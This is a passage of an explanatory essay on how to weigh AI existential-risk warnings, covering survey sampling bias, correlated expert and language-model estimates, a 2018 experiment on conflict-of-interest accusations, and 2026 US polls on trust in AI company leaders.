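How a survey's respondents are recruited can matter more than how many there are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the 2023 extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' average. People who attend such events are probably already worried. Surveys of AI risk specialists have a similar problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 specialists, and 20% of the people invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Specialists know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but some will have chosen the work because they were already afraid.

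Agreement is also weak evidence if people have copied one another. In the invented example, one disinterested warning raises belief to 79%. A second warning raises it to 97% if the speaker reached the same view independently, but leaves it at 79% if the speaker merely trusts the first. The same problem probably affects the November 2026 study, in which 241 language models estimated the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and they disagreed far less than human experts do. But according to the study, the models were probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Human researchers read those polls too, so their estimates may not be independent either.

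The surveys therefore support part of what the companies say. Many researchers with no stake in Anthropic take the danger seriously, so its executives can't have invented the idea for profit. But the typical researcher in 2023 put the risk at or below the low end of Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates, and few named it as their main worry.

### How an alleged conflict of interest affects belief

Accusing scientists of a conflict of interest can reduce belief in their claims as much as criticising their research does. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues tested this in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), first on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from 39 states.

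Each participant read 24 scientific claims, half of which were included to disguise the study's purpose. The other 12 were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion about them. One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers, according to a Dr. Martinez. Six of these 12 appeared alone, and each of the other six came with a different kind of attack. For example, some participants read that Dr. Martinez's study had no control group, and others read that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for more than eight years.

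Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The table shows how much each attack changed the average rating compared with the same claims presented alone. A negative number means less support.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist invented data for this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist invented data for an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
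| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist had a degree from a poor university | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The first four attacks each reduced support moderately, with no statistically significant differences between them. The last two had no clear effect. Participants apparently cared more about a scientist's honesty than competence.

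Treating a consultant's fee as seriously as invented data is hard to defend, because a fee only gives a reason to check the evidence, while invented data destroys it. But the participants in the study by Barnes and colleagues knew nothing about the subject and could not check the claims. They had to take each one on trust, which is when a speaker's interest matters most. The researchers say they measured what influences people, not what should influence them.

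The result may not carry over fully to AI. In the experiments, every scientist with a conflict of interest had made a claim that favoured the company paying them, as Huang does when he plays down the danger of AI. When an executive warns about a product he sells, it is less obvious that the claim helps his company, and people might discount it less. AI is also familiar, so one sentence about someone's finances may matter less than it did with foot powder. Still, the experiments suggest why the accusation is so popular. Pointing out that Amodei owns Anthropic shares takes a minute, and it may impress listeners as much as months of testing whether a model is dangerous.

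### Do people trust the companies' warnings?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and most also worry about the danger they warn of. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since the two figures add up to 147%, at least 47% must have held both views.

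A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September shows a similar pattern. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. More people thought slowing down would be good (55%) than bad (13%), yet 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The polls don't show whether people believed the executives or had reached the same view in other ways, such as through films, news of hacking or experience with chatbots. The questions also didn't cover whether the warnings were sincere. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, but a person in the other 73% might still trust Amodei to describe the dangers honestly.

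Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) comes closer to separating trust in the speaker from belief in the warning. In March and April, 1,087 adults gave spoken answers to open questions. One question quoted Musk's claim that the danger of AI is "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads", and respondents said whether they trusted him to manage it. A majority didn't, although his warning made sense to many of them. Without prompting, several raised the contradiction of building what one warns about, as in Walton's example of the smoking parent.

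A survey could directly measure the effect of the speaker's interest by showing randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to Amodei, to a professor with no company, or to nobody, and comparing how much each group believed it. Most people seem to want a system that doesn't depend on trusting executives. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% said AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down.
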